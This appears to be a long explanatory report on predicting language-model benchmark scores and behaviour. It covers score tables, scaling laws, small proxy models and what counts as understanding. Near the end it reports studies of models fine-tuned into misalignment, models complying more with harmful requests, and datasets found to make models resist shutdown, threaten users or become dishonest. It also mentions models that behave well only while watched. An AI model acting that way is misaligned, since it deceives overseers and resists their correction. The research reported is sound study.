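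Now suppose the developer trained the target on many science questions, and it actually scores 38%. A second term could account for the extra eight points, with u₂ measuring how much each model was trained on science questions. But the forecaster can't work out the target's u₂ from mathematics and coding scores that this training didn't affect. They would need its score on another science benchmark or information about its training data.

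Real tables need an adjustment first, because multiplying percentages can give more than 100%. Zeng and Papailiopoulos convert each percentage s to log-odds, ln(s/(100 − s)). Going from 50% to 90% adds 2.2 on this scale, and going from 90% to 99% adds another 2.4, so the last few points count as hard to gain. After putting all the benchmarks on a common scale, they fit

x(m,b) ≈ overall average + model offset + benchmark offset + u₁(m)v₁(b) + u₂(m)v₂(b)

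where x is the adjusted score. The offsets show how strong the model is and how easy the benchmark is, and the last two terms correct for particular strengths and weaknesses. A penalty on large values of u and v stops the method from drawing extreme conclusions from a few scores.

Only 23% of the score table was filled in. The researchers hid known scores and tried to predict them with different numbers of factors, and two factors worked best. The first factor follows general capability, and all 133 benchmarks count towards it in the same direction. The second separates coding and long-document tasks from competition mathematics and web research.

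### How close the estimates come

When half of each model's known scores were hidden, the median error in predicting them was 4.6 points, compared with about 10 for guessing each benchmark's average. The exact method seems to matter little. *Submodular Benchmark Selection* (2026) predicts missing scores from only the benchmarks' averages and the correlations between benchmarks, and found that low-rank completion was not significantly better. In *SimBA* (2025), a method that averages the results of similar models needed scores on just one dataset to predict the rest of two well-known benchmark collections with negligible error.

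A forecaster doesn't need older models from the target's developer. When Zeng and Papailiopoulos hid every other model from the same company, the prediction errors did not clearly increase, but they did increase when the hidden models were those with the most similar scores, whoever made them.

Some apparent skill at this task may be memory. Zeng and Papailiopoulos gave GPT-5.5 the scores of the target model and the five models most similar to it, and asked it to estimate the missing score. Its median error was 3.5 points when it could see the names of the models and benchmarks, and 4.7 points when it couldn't. The names may have helped it recall published scores, in which case part of its advantage came from leaked answers.

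In a harder test, the forecaster predicted the scores of 27 models, using for each one a table that contained only models released earlier. The typical median error was 9.2 points when the forecaster knew one of the new model's scores, 4.8 with five and 2.6 with ten. These figures understate the forecaster's error because they count the known scores as predictions with zero error. Grok 3 Beta had only 21 scores, so with ten of them known, its reported median of 0.5 points is roughly the smallest of the 11 real errors.

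Individual estimates can also be far off. Zeng and Papailiopoulos calculated ranges that should contain the true score 90% of the time, and these were typically 27 points wide. With a forecast of 60%, the true score might therefore be anywhere from about 46% to 74%. That is precise enough to tell a weak model from a strong one, but not to tell whether a model crosses a particular threshold.

### When every model gets the same preparation

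If training on similar questions explains many of the differences between models' profiles, training every model on the same questions should make the table simpler. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt tested this in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (2026), using 61 open models and 24 benchmarks. Before each test, they fine-tuned every model on that benchmark's own training questions, which produced 1,464 fine-tuned models.

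The resulting table was close to rank one. A single factor accounted for 86% of the variation across all the models and 93% within one family. Different benchmarks also ranked the models more consistently. The researchers measured this with Kendall's τ:

τ = (pairs of models ranked in the same order − pairs ranked in opposite orders) / all pairs

The average τ between two benchmarks rose from 0.52 to 0.76. Ignoring ties, this means two benchmarks agreed on about 76% of pairs before the fine-tuning and 88% after. The models had at most 14 billion weights, so the largest models might behave differently.

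A forecaster who knows how capable a model is in general can therefore predict fairly well how it will compare with others once its developer has prepared it for a task. When the models haven't been equally prepared, it helps to know what each was trained on. Developers know this about their own models and outsiders usually don't, so a developer should be able to predict more accurately than the table on tasks that its training data covered unusually well or badly. Doing so would show some knowledge of the particular model, though a list of its training datasets might be enough.

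### Adding compute to the table

Ruan and colleagues combined score tables with scaling laws in 2024, in a method called observational scaling laws. As *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) explains, the method predicts benchmark scores from a short list of capabilities instead of directly from a model's size:

score on benchmark b = 1 / (1 + e^(−(α + β₁s₁ + β₂s₂ + …)))

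The capabilities s₁, s₂ and so on come from the model's other benchmark scores, while α and the βs describe the benchmark being predicted. Models in the same family share the rate at which their capabilities grow with scale. This lets a forecaster combine published results from many families, whereas an ordinary scaling law needs a series of models trained in the same way. Ruan and colleagues fitted the curves to weaker models and extended them to stronger ones, and their predictions were better than those based on size or compute alone.

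Later work is less favourable. *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (2025) criticises the method for using a separate scaling coefficient for every combination of model family and benchmark, and reports that it fits and predicts poorly. On Zeng and Papailiopoulos's table, the method's median error was 5.9 points using the eight most common benchmarks, compared with 4.6 for theirs. They still consider the older method the better choice when all the known models are weaker than the target.

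In the more recent *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) estimated the benchmark scores that a given amount of pretraining compute makes possible. They used results from about 7,000 models released between 2022 and 2026. For each of six benchmarks, they fitted an S-shaped curve of score against pretraining compute that about 98% of post-trained models should fall below. At 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, the curves reach 83% on a test of following instructions and 54% on hard mathematics problems.

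They then fitted the curves to earlier models and checked them on later ones. On four benchmarks, the share of later models below the curve stayed within two percentage points of 98%. On mathematics, the curve kept moving upwards, so an old curve would set the limit too low.

Even with a stable curve, a forecaster can only estimate roughly how high the target could score. On knowledge tests, models that had only been pretrained already scored close to the curve, but on mathematics and instruction following they scored well below it. For those last two kinds of task, the forecaster also has to judge how well the developer's post-training worked.

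### Forecasting a benchmark that no model has taken

A score table doesn't help with a completely new benchmark, because the table has no scores for it. The forecaster could get scores by running public models on the test if they have the questions, but with only a description, they have to estimate how hard the test is.

Park and colleagues built PRECOG, a dataset of 2,290 results from 1,519 papers. GPT-5's forecasts on PRECOG from descriptions alone were off by about 15 points on average. The average error fell to 9.9 points for its most confident forecasts. On the questions that human experts also answered, GPT-5's error was 13.6 points, six points lower than the experts'.

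Because the results come from published papers, a forecaster might remember them or look them up. Park and colleagues removed names and results from the descriptions, and separately tested the forecasters on papers published after the forecasters' training data ended. In the February 2026 version of the study, GPT-5's error was almost the same on these papers (14.6 points) as on older ones (14.7), so memory probably explains little of its accuracy.

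Search was harder to control. GPT-5's built-in web search made about 70% of the source papers identifiable in one check. Park and colleagues switched to a search tool that excluded each result's source papers, which reduced the error only slightly, from 14.7 to 14.0 points. They also collected 79 results from new papers in September 2025 and had GPT-5 forecast them before search engines had indexed the papers. Its error was 15.0 points without search and 14.0 with it, compared with 25.5 for guessing the average. Later papers sometimes repeat earlier results, so the main dataset could still contain some leaks.

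The main dataset covers only GPT-4 and GPT-4o, whose general ability was well known by then. GPT-5 was therefore mostly estimating each benchmark's difficulty, which requires little knowledge of how either model differs from others of similar strength.

### The strongest models

A regulator will often want to test a model that is better than any before it, and such a model may have no close match in the table. *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark* (Zhang, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) studied a related problem. It compared 11 methods on 19 benchmarks for predicting a model's full score from its answers to at most 50 of the questions, using other models' answers to the whole benchmark.

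A simple method worked well when the target models were chosen at random. It picked 50 questions at random and used the other models' results to estimate how scores on those questions relate to full scores. Its error was 37% lower than that of averaging the target's results on the 50 questions. But when the targets were the best models and the forecaster had full results only from weaker ones, most methods did no better than that average. One method, which uses the other models' results to adjust the average, still beat it, but only modestly.

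Zeng and Papailiopoulos found that high-scoring models were easier to predict than low-scoring ones. This is consistent with the other result because their table usually included models about as strong as the target. When they predicted the newest third of their models, training on the oldest third gave worse results than training on the middle third. They also warn that their method can't reliably predict a model with an unusual profile.

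The table is therefore least reliable when a new model is far ahead of all the others. If several companies release models of similar strength within a few months, the first may be hard to predict this way, but the later ones will have a close match.

### How release dates mislead

Newer models need much less compute than older ones to reach the same benchmark score. Better designs and training methods may explain this, but developers have also increasingly chosen training data that resembles the benchmarks. König and colleagues therefore describe calendar time as a confounder, something that affects both the supposed cause and the outcome. Newer models have newer designs and more benchmark-like training data, so comparing them with older models doesn't show which of these reduced the compute needed.

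A forecaster can ignore this problem as long as both trends continue and the test resembles existing benchmarks. Suppose a new model scores 20 points higher than an older one on public mathematics tests, with 12 points coming from practice on similar questions and eight from general improvement. A forecast of a 20-point gain could be about right on another familiar test. On a test unlike anything in the training data, the gain might be only eight points, which would make the forecast 12 points too high.

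Fine-tuning every model on the task before testing would remove much of the difference in how much training they have had on it. But König and colleagues point out that the test would then measure how easily a model adapts rather than what pretraining achieved. An administrator who wants to know how a model will behave on release has to test it without this extra fine-tuning.

### Questions that general capability already answers

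If a model's general capability largely determines the answer to a question, a correct forecast is little evidence that the developer understands that model. The administrator can check for this by estimating the target's score from the score table before the test and using that estimate as the proxy baseline. In the small example, the table's estimate for science is 30% and the target scores 38%. A forecaster who predicts 30% adds nothing to the baseline, but one who predicts 36% because they know about the science questions in the training data removes three-quarters of its error.

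The most useful questions are about behaviour that differs between equally capable models. The evidence that safety tests provide such questions is mixed. In Zeng and Papailiopoulos's table, a suite of safety tests was the hardest to predict from any single other benchmark, with a correlation of 0.62, compared with 0.97 for a typical benchmark. But some of the high correlations come from as few as five models, and so small a sample can make unrelated benchmarks look similar. PRECOG also gives little sign that safety scores are especially hard to forecast. GPT-5 was off by 15.8 points on 63 safety results and by 14.5 on tests of knowledge.

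An administrator therefore can't assume that the table will give poor predictions for a question just because it concerns safety. A large prediction error also isn't enough to make a question useful, because the score may be unpredictable only because the test is noisy. Running the test several times on an existing model would show how much of the error is due to chance, which no knowledge of the target could remove.

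## Whether extrapolating from small runs counts as understanding

Even when neither general capability nor chance settles a question, a developer may still answer it well by watching small copies of the target. Hubinger's objection implies that such a developer deserves no credit. The argument has three steps:

1. A copied result can be right even if the forecaster has no account of why the model behaves that way.
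2. A test of understanding should give credit only to forecasts that depend on such an account.
3. A copied result should therefore earn no credit.

Some people who copy a correct result from a small model can't explain it, but that doesn't show that nobody who copies a result can. Suppose a small model complies with 24% of a set of fraudulent requests and the target complies with 25%. A forecaster who copied the 24% may have no idea why neither figure is 5%. But they may also have worked out which model's result to copy, choosing this small model over three others because they knew it had the same safety training as the target.

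Whether a test should credit only forecasts that depend on an account is harder to say, because it turns on what understanding is.

### Understanding as something people can do

Barman, Caron and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Benchmark for Scientific Understanding in Humans and Machines*, treat understanding as an ability that testers can measure by performance, as in an exam, without examining the internal workings of the person or machine. The lowest level is answering factual questions, which may only require looking up the answer in a database. The next is explaining why something happens, followed by working out what would happen if circumstances were different. Understanding comes in degrees, so someone who can explain a phenomenon but can't answer what-if questions about it still partly understands it.

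On this view, requiring an explanation before giving any credit is too strict, because knowing the facts counts for a little. But a developer who copies the small model's result knows a fact about the wrong model. The small model's 24% compliance rate is information about the target only if there is some reason to think the two models behave alike.

The philosophers of science Henk de Regt and Dennis Dieks hold that understanding takes more than knowing facts. *On scientific understanding with artificial intelligence* (2022) summarises their account, in which people can understand a phenomenon if there is an intelligible theory of it. A theory is intelligible to scientists if they can recognise its characteristic consequences "without performing exact calculations". For example, a climate scientist can tell without running a climate model that more carbon dioxide will warm the planet, but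 would need the model to work out by how much.

The copier has no theory and fails this test, but a fitted scaling law does surprisingly well. Anyone used to reading formulas can see from the earlier example, L = 1.8 + 1.6 × C^(−0.15), that extra compute helps less and less and that the loss has a floor of 1.8.

That may be too generous. In *Understanding, explanation, and intelligibility*, a review of de Regt's 2017 book, Lawler objects that the criterion commits de Regt to the controversial view that citing a correlation can provide understanding. Lawler also thinks that recognising a theory's consequences is a sign that the theory is intelligible rather than what makes it intelligible. An administrator can accept this second point without changing much, since a test can only detect signs.

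*The Illusion of Depth of Understanding* disagrees with Barman and colleagues about what understanding is, describing it as knowledge of what depends on what, not a special skill. But people with this knowledge can correctly infer what would have happened if things had been different, so both views support asking what-if questions.

A determined copier could answer those too, by training another small model for each one. According to *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2020), getting what-if answers from a model that stands in for the phenomenon is "not genuine counterfactual reasoning", which has to draw on knowledge of how the phenomenon works. Barman and colleagues, by contrast, want their framework to cover people working with the help of models, so the copier and the small models might pass together. A regulator should care about the difference when the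 developer will have no time to run a small model. If each answer takes a week of training, the developer will be little help on the day users find a new way round its safeguards.

### Behaviour that appears only when someone runs the model

Some behaviour may be impossible to work out without running a model or simulation. In *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, Humphreys (2009) calls a process epistemically opaque to a person if they don't know every element of it that matters for justifying its result. It is essentially opaque if they could never know all those elements. He argues that most computer simulations are essentially opaque to humans because the computations are too fast and complex for anyone to follow. In agent-based simulations, where many simulated individuals follow simple rules, running the program often produces large-scale patterns that nobody would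 have seen otherwise.

Large neural networks also involve far more calculation than anyone can follow. A rule that credits only forecasts derived from an account of those calculations could therefore deny credit to every forecaster. Turner's guess that nobody could predict even a tiny language model without a breakthrough supports this concern.

People can recognise a pattern without following every step. Sullivan's *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* discusses Thomas Schelling's model of segregation, which uses two kinds of coin on a checkerboard. If fewer than 30% of a coin's neighbours are of its own kind, the coin moves to the nearest empty square, and this repeats until no coin has to move. The board ends up segregated, even though the rule would allow mixed neighbourhoods. Someone who has watched a few boards can predict that the next one will end up segregated without being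 able to say where any coin will land.

Small training runs can teach a forecaster general patterns in the same way.

### What goes into a good extrapolation

A developer who chooses a small model as a stand-in for a large one is already making a claim about the large one. König and colleagues point out that people who say there is a "scaling law" are usually claiming that results from small models will hold for large ones. The developer may assume that a change in training has the same effect at every size, or that the effect varies with size in a predictable way. For example, the best learning rate usually falls as models grow.

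Choosing a proxy model sometimes takes knowledge of how training works. Privacy researchers want to measure how much of its training data a model will leak. Repeating the pretraining would cost too much, so they often fine-tune a finished model on several passes over the data in question. König and colleagues explain that this tends to overestimate the leak, because repetition increases it, while models typically forget examples that they saw once, early in pretraining. A forecaster who knows this will distrust the fine-tuned proxy or adjust its result downwards, instead of just relying on the closest available model.

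Fitting a curve also involves more than copying the data. The standard formula for loss replaces a table of Delphi's 81 smaller runs with five constants, and it also predicts the loss at sizes that nobody has trained. The accuracy of these predictions depends on the choice of curve, and the data may not determine which curve is right.

The two datasets whose order reversed as the learning rate rose are a good example. By the simplified calculation for them, the first dataset's advantage over the second is

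advantage = 0.1η − 2η²

where η is the learning rate. A forecaster who tries rates of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.03 will find advantages of 0.0008, 0.0012 and 0.0012. A straight line through these points gives an advantage of 0.0027 at a rate of 0.1, but the true figure is a disadvantage of 0.01. Someone who knows that overshooting grows with the square of the step size would choose the right curve and see that the advantage disappears at 0.05. The two forecasters have the same three results, and only an account of how training works gives one of them a reason to prefer the curve that bends.

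A curve fitted to small runs may predict well even if no theory explains it. Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026) write in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* that, until recently, no theory could predict the exponents of scaling laws for any modern language model trained on real text. Developers had already been forecasting loss accurately for years. Either they had some understanding without being able to explain the exponents, or accurate forecasts of loss don't require understanding.

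Cagnetta and colleagues used two statistics of the text to derive the exponent for models limited by their training data. One is how quickly the correlation between two tokens fades with distance, and the other is how quickly uncertainty about the next token falls as more of the preceding text is available. They fitted no constants to training runs, and their predictions closely matched the results of training GPT-2-style and LLaMA-style models on two text datasets.

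A rough calculation shows how two such statistics could fix an exponent. Suppose the correlation between tokens n places apart shrinks as n^(−β), and the loss that a model could still remove by using more than n tokens of context shrinks as n^(−γ). The random error in a correlation measured from D tokens is about D^(−1/2), so the model can learn from tokens up to about D^(1/(2β)) places apart. This gives

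removable loss remaining ∝ D^(−γ/(2β))

If β is 1 and γ is 0.5, the exponent is 0.25, and 16 times as much data halves the remaining loss. If the text's correlations fade faster, with β at 2 and γ unchanged, halving the remaining loss takes 256 times as much data. A forecaster with the theory could work out this difference by measuring the text, while one with only a fitted curve would need new training runs.

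### What engineers know about small ships

Engineers who test small physical models have the same problem, but they know more about when a small model is a good guide. Sterrett, in *Scale Modeling*, explains that the small system has to share certain ratios with the large one. For waves and other surface effects the important ratio is the Froude number, and for turbulent flow it is the Reynolds number:

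Froude number = u / √(gL)

Reynolds number = ρuL / μ

Here u is speed, L is length, g is the strength of gravity, and ρ and μ are the density and viscosity of the fluid. Suppose a 100-metre ship travels at 10 metres per second, and a 4-metre model of it floats in the same water. The model must travel at 2 metres per second to match the ship's Froude number, but at 250 metres per second, roughly the cruising speed of an airliner, to match its Reynolds number, so no speed matches both.

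Sterrett notes that a scale model generally cannot match all the forces exactly unless it is full size, which for a language model would mean training the target itself. Engineers therefore match the ratios that matter most for the behaviour they are studying, estimate the resulting errors (called scale effects), and often build separate models for separate questions. They also distort some models on purpose. A river model with the same scale in every direction would be so shallow that the riverbed would affect the water far too much, so modellers make it deeper than true scale.

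An engineer testing a scale model of a ship doesn't need a theory that predicts the ship's behaviour. As Sterrett explains, one can find the relevant ratios by knowing which quantities are involved, without knowing the equations that connect them. The engineer can't say what the ship will do before running the model, but knows why the result should carry over, how to convert it and where it is likely to be wrong. It would be odd to say this shows no understanding.

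AI developers have rules of this kind for some purposes. For example, a scaling recipe, as König and colleagues call it, sets how the learning rate and other settings should change as a model grows. But nobody seems to have worked out what would have to match for a small model to refuse the same requests as a large one, so a forecaster who extrapolates refusals is relying on a resemblance between the models that may not be enough.

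### Saying in advance where the stand-in will fail

If choosing a proxy is a substantive claim, the forecaster should be able to say beforehand where the proxy will fail, since anyone can find a reason for a miss afterwards. For example, small models can't show behaviours that appear only above a certain size, so a forecaster who relies on them should say whether to expect such a threshold.

Sullivan's work suggests also looking for evidence that connects the model to the real thing. She calls a lack of such evidence link uncertainty, and argues that it is the main obstacle to understanding something through a model. Schelling's board showed one way segregation could arise, but it couldn't explain any actual city until researchers found some evidence, many years later, that preferences about neighbours affect where people move.

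Sullivan compares three neural networks whose inner workings are equally obscure. One identifies skin cancer from photographs of moles. The link is strong because doctors already use a mole's appearance to decide what to investigate, though the network is unreliable on darker skin because its training images mostly showed white skin. Another, Deep Patient, predicts diseases from medical records. It did poorly on diabetes without complications, and its builders suspected this was because doctors test for diabetes at routine check-ups. If so, the network was partly relying on doctors' decisions to order tests.

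The last network compared pairs of photographs from dating sites, one of a gay person and one of a straight person, and picked out the gay person in 91% of pairs of men and 83% of pairs of women. But it relied partly on grooming and how people pose for dating photos, so its accuracy was poor evidence for the theory its makers hoped to support, that hormones before birth affect both faces and sexual orientation.

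A proxy can be useful to a forecaster who understands it no better than the target, provided there is good evidence that the two are correlated. But Sullivan's cases don't show that knowing how a model works is unimportant. Deep patient's builders found a weak link by asking what the network had picked up on, and a hospital that changed its testing policy would want to know the answer. Jensen's *Uncertainties about Link Uncertainty* (2026) challenges Sullivan's comparison with simple models like Schelling's and treats machine-learning models as phenomenological models, which capture regularities without deriving them from an underlying theory. Most fitted scaling laws are also phenomenological.

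An administrator can score forecasters on how well they predict where their proxy will fail. Suppose a test has 20 questions, and the forecaster marks five on which they expect the proxy to be badly wrong. The proxy is badly wrong on six, including four of those five. Someone who marked five at random would catch 1.5 on average, and would catch four or more only about 1.4% of the time. Marking every question earns no credit, because anyone who marked all 20 would catch all six. A high score shows that the forecaster knows something the proxy's results alone don't reveal. It doesn't prove that they have an explanation, since a forecaster with two proxies could mark the questions on which the two disagree.

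### Three forecasters with the same score

Suppose three forecasters take a test in which they predict how often a trillion-weight model will agree with a user's false claim. All three predict 40%, and they are right.

The copier took the figure from an older model of the same size. The curve-fitter trained models with 1, 10 and 100 billion weights, found rates of 10%, 20% and 30%, and added another ten points. The theorist looked at the post-training data, in which people had chosen between pairs of answers and the model had learned to produce the kind they preferred. When the user had made a false claim, these raters preferred the answer that agreed with it 40% of the time. The theorist thinks that larger models learn the raters' preferences more completely:

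agreement rate = b + s(r − b)

Here b is the rate before post-training (10%), r is the raters' rate, and s is how completely a model of a given size learns the raters' preferences, from 0 for the smallest model to 1 for the target.

The test itself can't separate the three, but further questions can.

| Further question | Copier | Curve-fitter | Theorist |
|---|---|---|---|
| What if the target had ten times as many weights? | 40% | 50% | 40% |
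| What if new raters preferred agreement only 4% of the time? | 40% | 40% | 4% |
| With the new raters, would larger models agree more or less often than smaller ones? | No answer | More | Less |
| When would your method fail? | When the older model differs from the target | When the recipe changes or the trend levels off | When something besides the raters affects agreement |

The theorist expects no change in a still larger model because s can't rise above 1. The copier gives the same answer without a reason, so this question alone can't tell them apart. Asking about a change of raters is more revealing because, under the formula, the four sizes of model would then agree 10%, 8%, 6% and 4% of the time, reversing the effect of size. The theorist's statement about failure is also more useful because it gives the administrator something to check, while the copier's could be made about any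 stand-in.

The table doesn't show whose prediction would be right. If the model had learned from polite conversations in its pretraining data to agree with people, changing the raters might make little difference, and 40% would be closer than 4%. Real theorists sometimes lose to copiers, as Claude Opus 5.5 did when it forecast side effects from theories of human personality. They also sometimes win, as AI forecasters did when they predicted the effect of a code change from its description.

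The curve-fitter could also match the theorist's forecast by repeating the small runs with the new raters. If the theorist is right, those runs would produce rates of 10%, 8% and 6%, and the curve-fitter would forecast 4%. The further questions therefore distinguish the two only if the administrator asks them when it is too late to run new experiments.

Without new experiments, the curve-fitter may still understand something the test didn't cover. *A Contextual Approach to Technological Understanding and Its Assessment* (2025) argues that different types of technological understanding correspond to different sets of what-if questions, which can be about changes in circumstances or in a device's design. A scaling law helps answer questions about design, such as what more weights or more data would do. Most questions in prediction tests are about circumstances, such as whether the model will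 comply if the request is in Welsh or if web search is available. A person can be good at designing models and have little idea how they will behave after release.

An administrator could therefore report two scores. The first would measure accuracy, and a copied forecast would earn full credit. The second would measure how far the forecaster beat the proxy baseline on what-if questions, so copying would earn nothing. The argument against copied results holds only for the second score.

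### Whether a safety decision needs understanding

A regulator deciding whether to allow a release might care only about accuracy. If the copier's forecasts have been within two points of the truth for every model over five years, the regulator has good reason to believe the next one. Decades of research in other fields have shown that simple statistical formulas often predict better than expert judgement. A regulator also doesn't need an explanation to block a model that is reliably forecast to help people build weapons.

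But a track record is weak evidence about rare events. If a method has made n forecasts without a serious miss, the upper bound on its miss rate is about 3/n at 95% confidence. So 300 such forecasts rule out a miss rate above 1%, but ruling out a rate above one in a million would take three million. Even these bounds assume that future cases resemble past ones, and a model that behaves well only while it is being watched could pass every test in the record.

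An explanation also helps a developer fix the problem. The theorist would suggest changing the raters, while the copier knows only that 40% is too high.

Inductive risk is the risk of harm from accepting a claim that turns out to be false. In *Inductive Risk, Understanding, and Opaque Machine Learning Models* (2022), Sullivan argues that when this risk is greater, scientists need stronger evidence that a model matches the world and more transparency about the model itself.

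For harms that are common, measurable and reversible, reliable prediction seems to be enough. A developer that predicts how often its model will agree with false claims can check the forecast against real conversations within days of release and retrain the model if it was wrong. For rare or irreversible harms, nobody can build the necessary track record. The regulator then needs either a convincing explanation of why the model won't cause such harms or safeguards that prevent them even if the model acts to cause them.

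A developer's confidence in its own account is not enough because, as Barman and colleagues point out, people can feel that they understand something when they don't. The regulator would have to test the account with what-if questions about situations it can stage, then rely on the account in situations it can't. Both the copier and the theorist have to trust that what held in tested cases will hold in untested ones, but the theorist has said what this depends on, so others can look for signs that it has changed.

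## Choosing behaviours that small models mispredict

What-if questions can separate a developer who understands its model from one who copies a stand-in's answers, but only if the stand-in gets some of them wrong. Behaviours that stand-ins are likely to mispredict include those that appear only in large models, trends that reverse as models grow, effects that depend on a particular model's earlier training, and surprising side effects of fine-tuning. Researchers have documented examples of each, but several of the older ones later proved easier to predict than they first seemed.

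### Behaviours that appear only in large models

*Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) describes an arithmetic test on which a model with 6 billion weights scored 1%, one with 13 billion scored 8% and one with 175 billion scored 80%. Anyone who assumed the largest model would behave like the two smaller ones would have expected it to fail. But a follow-up study found that some such jumps become gradual under more continuous measures of success. Suppose each answer has five digits, and the three models get 40%, 60% and 95.6% of individual digits right. They would then get about 1%, 8% and 80% of whole answers right, and a forecaster who tracked digit accuracy would have expected the largest model to improve.

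Poor tuning can also hide a trend. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, trained small models with many random combinations of settings, such as the learning rate. Only 7.9% of combinations came close to the best loss in models with 4 million weights, compared with 28.1% in models with 134 million. Someone who tries four random combinations therefore has a 72% chance of finding no good one at the smaller size and a 27% chance at the larger. Lourie and colleagues could see no scaling law with four combinations per size, and needed 256 for an accurate one. An administrator who uses badly tuned proxies could pick questions that a more patient forecaster would answer correctly using better-tuned ones.

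The best current example is the misalignment that follows fine-tuning on insecure code. Schreiber and Goldstein found it consistently in only two open models, both with over 200 billion weights. On a ten-point scale, the insecure code lowered the larger model's alignment score by 3.1 points in one run and 4.4 in the other, and the smaller one's by 1.0 and 1.2. Across 13 models, the correlation between size and the strength of the effect was 0.67.

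The size threshold also depends on the training data. Schreiber and Goldstein cite work in which Qwen3-32B showed no misalignment after training on insecure code but a rate of about 42% after training on medical data. A 32-billion-weight proxy would therefore miss the effect of the insecure code. Size isn't sufficient either, because the pretrained-only version of the largest model became misaligned in only one of two runs.

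### Trends that change direction

Models get worse at some tasks as they grow. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes one called hindsight neglect, which asks whether a bet was worth taking given its odds, when the actual result points the other way. Small models scored about the same as guessing, and models trained with more than about 10²² arithmetic operations scored worse. But *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* notes that some tasks like this turn out to be U-shaped, with still larger models improving again, so an old example of decline may no longer hold for a new target model.

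Other reversals depend on how the tester asks the question. *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) identifies 115 problems on which small models averaged 66.1% and large ones 41.5%, but requiring brief answers can reverse that order. *On the Limits of Scale* (2026) retested 375 cases in which a larger model that handles images and text had done worse than a smaller one. When both models reasoned step by step, the typical gap disappeared, and the larger model did better in 101 cases. The smaller model kept a clear lead in 96 cases, which are better candidates for the test than the rest, though they concern ability rather than harmful behaviour.

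A safety example comes from *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation* (2026), which studies models that learn repeatedly from their own answers. One experiment used harmful requests and a fixed cue, the word "Excellent". Afterwards, the smallest Qwen3 model, with 0.6 billion weights, complied with harmful requests less often. Larger models complied more often than before, and the increase grew steadily with size up to 32 billion weights. Part of the reason is that the smaller models were more compliant to begin with.

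A forecaster who copied the smallest model's result would predict the wrong direction here. But one who ran three or four sizes would see the trend and could extend it to the target. To make both methods fail, the administrator needs a behaviour whose trend changes between the largest proxy and the target.

### Effects of a model's earlier training

Two models trained with the same recipe can respond differently to the same fine-tuning. Subliminal learning is a less clear example of this than it once seemed, because later studies found preferences passing between model families. Yang and Park (2026) give a newer example in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*. They trained 278 small models on statements about distances and other geometric relations between 5,175 cities. The models differed only in their random starting weights and the order of their training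 data, and their final losses were all within 5% of each other.

Yang and Park then fine-tuned each model to work out the angle between two lines, each joining a pair of cities. In the training questions, all four cities were in the Americas or all four were elsewhere. On new questions of the same sort, the median model was right 89% of the time. On questions that mixed the two groups of cities, accuracy ranged from 7% to 50%. Neither pretraining loss nor accuracy on the unmixed questions reliably predicted which models would do well.

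A sibling trained on the same recipe is a poor proxy. Only 15 of the 278 models scored 30% or more on the mixed questions. A forecaster asked whether the target will reach 30% would be right about 90% of the time by copying the result of a random sibling, but 95% of the time by always answering "no".

Examining the target model's internal activity is more informative. Before fine-tuning, Yang and Park measured how well a simple formula could read information from each model's internal activity. The top tenth of models on this measure included 7 of the best 15, compared with 1.5 expected by chance. They also trained two poor models to match a good model's internal representation of the cities, which raised the poor models' accuracy on mixed questions to about 28%. Training them to match the good model's outputs instead left them at about 7%. Two models can therefore behave very similarly before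 fine-tuning but differ in what they can learn from it.

Knowing a particular model helps in answering this kind of question, but the evidence comes mostly from an artificial task. Yang and Park repeated the transfer of internal representations in two small Pythia language models and got similar results. They didn't test whether large models trained with the same recipe differ as much.

### Side effects that readers don't expect

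Some training datasets have had side effects that surprised developers. Ye and colleagues, at the research organisation Transluce and the University of California, Berkeley, cite a dataset of business skills that Anthropic used to train Claude Opus 4.7. The dataset made the model more dishonest, which became apparent only after release. Researchers knew of just a few dozen such datasets, so Ye and colleagues built a system to find more.

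Ye and colleagues looked for datasets that cause a chosen behaviour, read like ordinary training data and give readers no reason to expect the behaviour. One search method starts with short descriptions of possible datasets, has an AI write the examples, fine-tunes a model on them, and then keeps and modifies the most successful descriptions. Another trains an AI to rewrite real data so that fine-tuning on the data pushes a model towards the behaviour. Two more methods come from research on subliminal learning. Each dataset has about 150 examples. During the search, they fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B, which has only 1.7 billion weights.

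The search produced 9,119 candidate datasets. A stronger AI judge then rescored the fine-tuned models' answers, and 6,575 passed. These datasets cover eight behaviours, including resisting shutdown, threatening the user and answering as if living in the nineteenth century. One dataset consists of everyday questions unrelated to distress, but a model fine-tuned on it responds to criticism with repeated apologies.

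Ye and colleagues next fine-tuned five other models on every dataset: two Llama models (1 and 3 billion weights) and three Qwen models (4, 8 and 14 billion). The table gives the share of datasets whose side effect appeared in all five. The last two rows depend on how well three AI readers had picked each dataset's side effect from a list.

| Datasets | Side effect appeared in all five models |
|---|---|
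| Whole collection | 72% |
| Nineteenth-century persona | 85% |
| Drunk driving | 55% |
| AI readers predicted the effect | 84% |
| No AI reader predicted the effect | 53% |

Human experts found the effects hard to foresee. Twenty-one machine-learning researchers read datasets from a sample of 64 and predicted which of the eight listed behaviours each would cause. In 63% of trials, they chose a behaviour that the dataset did cause. Random guessing would score 50%, because many datasets cause several behaviours. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 86%, though it often succeeded by answering "resisting shutdown", which two-thirds of the sample caused. When only the behaviour each dataset was meant to cause counted as correct, the researchers scored 21% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 57%, compared with 12.5% for random guessing.

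However, a proxy may correctly predict effects that surprise readers. The search could find only effects that appear in a model with 1.7 billion weights, so a forecaster who fine-tuned that model would have seen all of them. For 72% of the datasets, copying that model's result would also have given the right prediction for all five other models. Ye and colleagues conclude that the side effects depend largely on the data rather than on the particular model, which fits Chen and colleagues' finding that the dataset mattered more than the model or the failure mode. As it stands, the collection is a good test of whether forecasters can read training data, but it does little to stop them from succeeding with a proxy instead.

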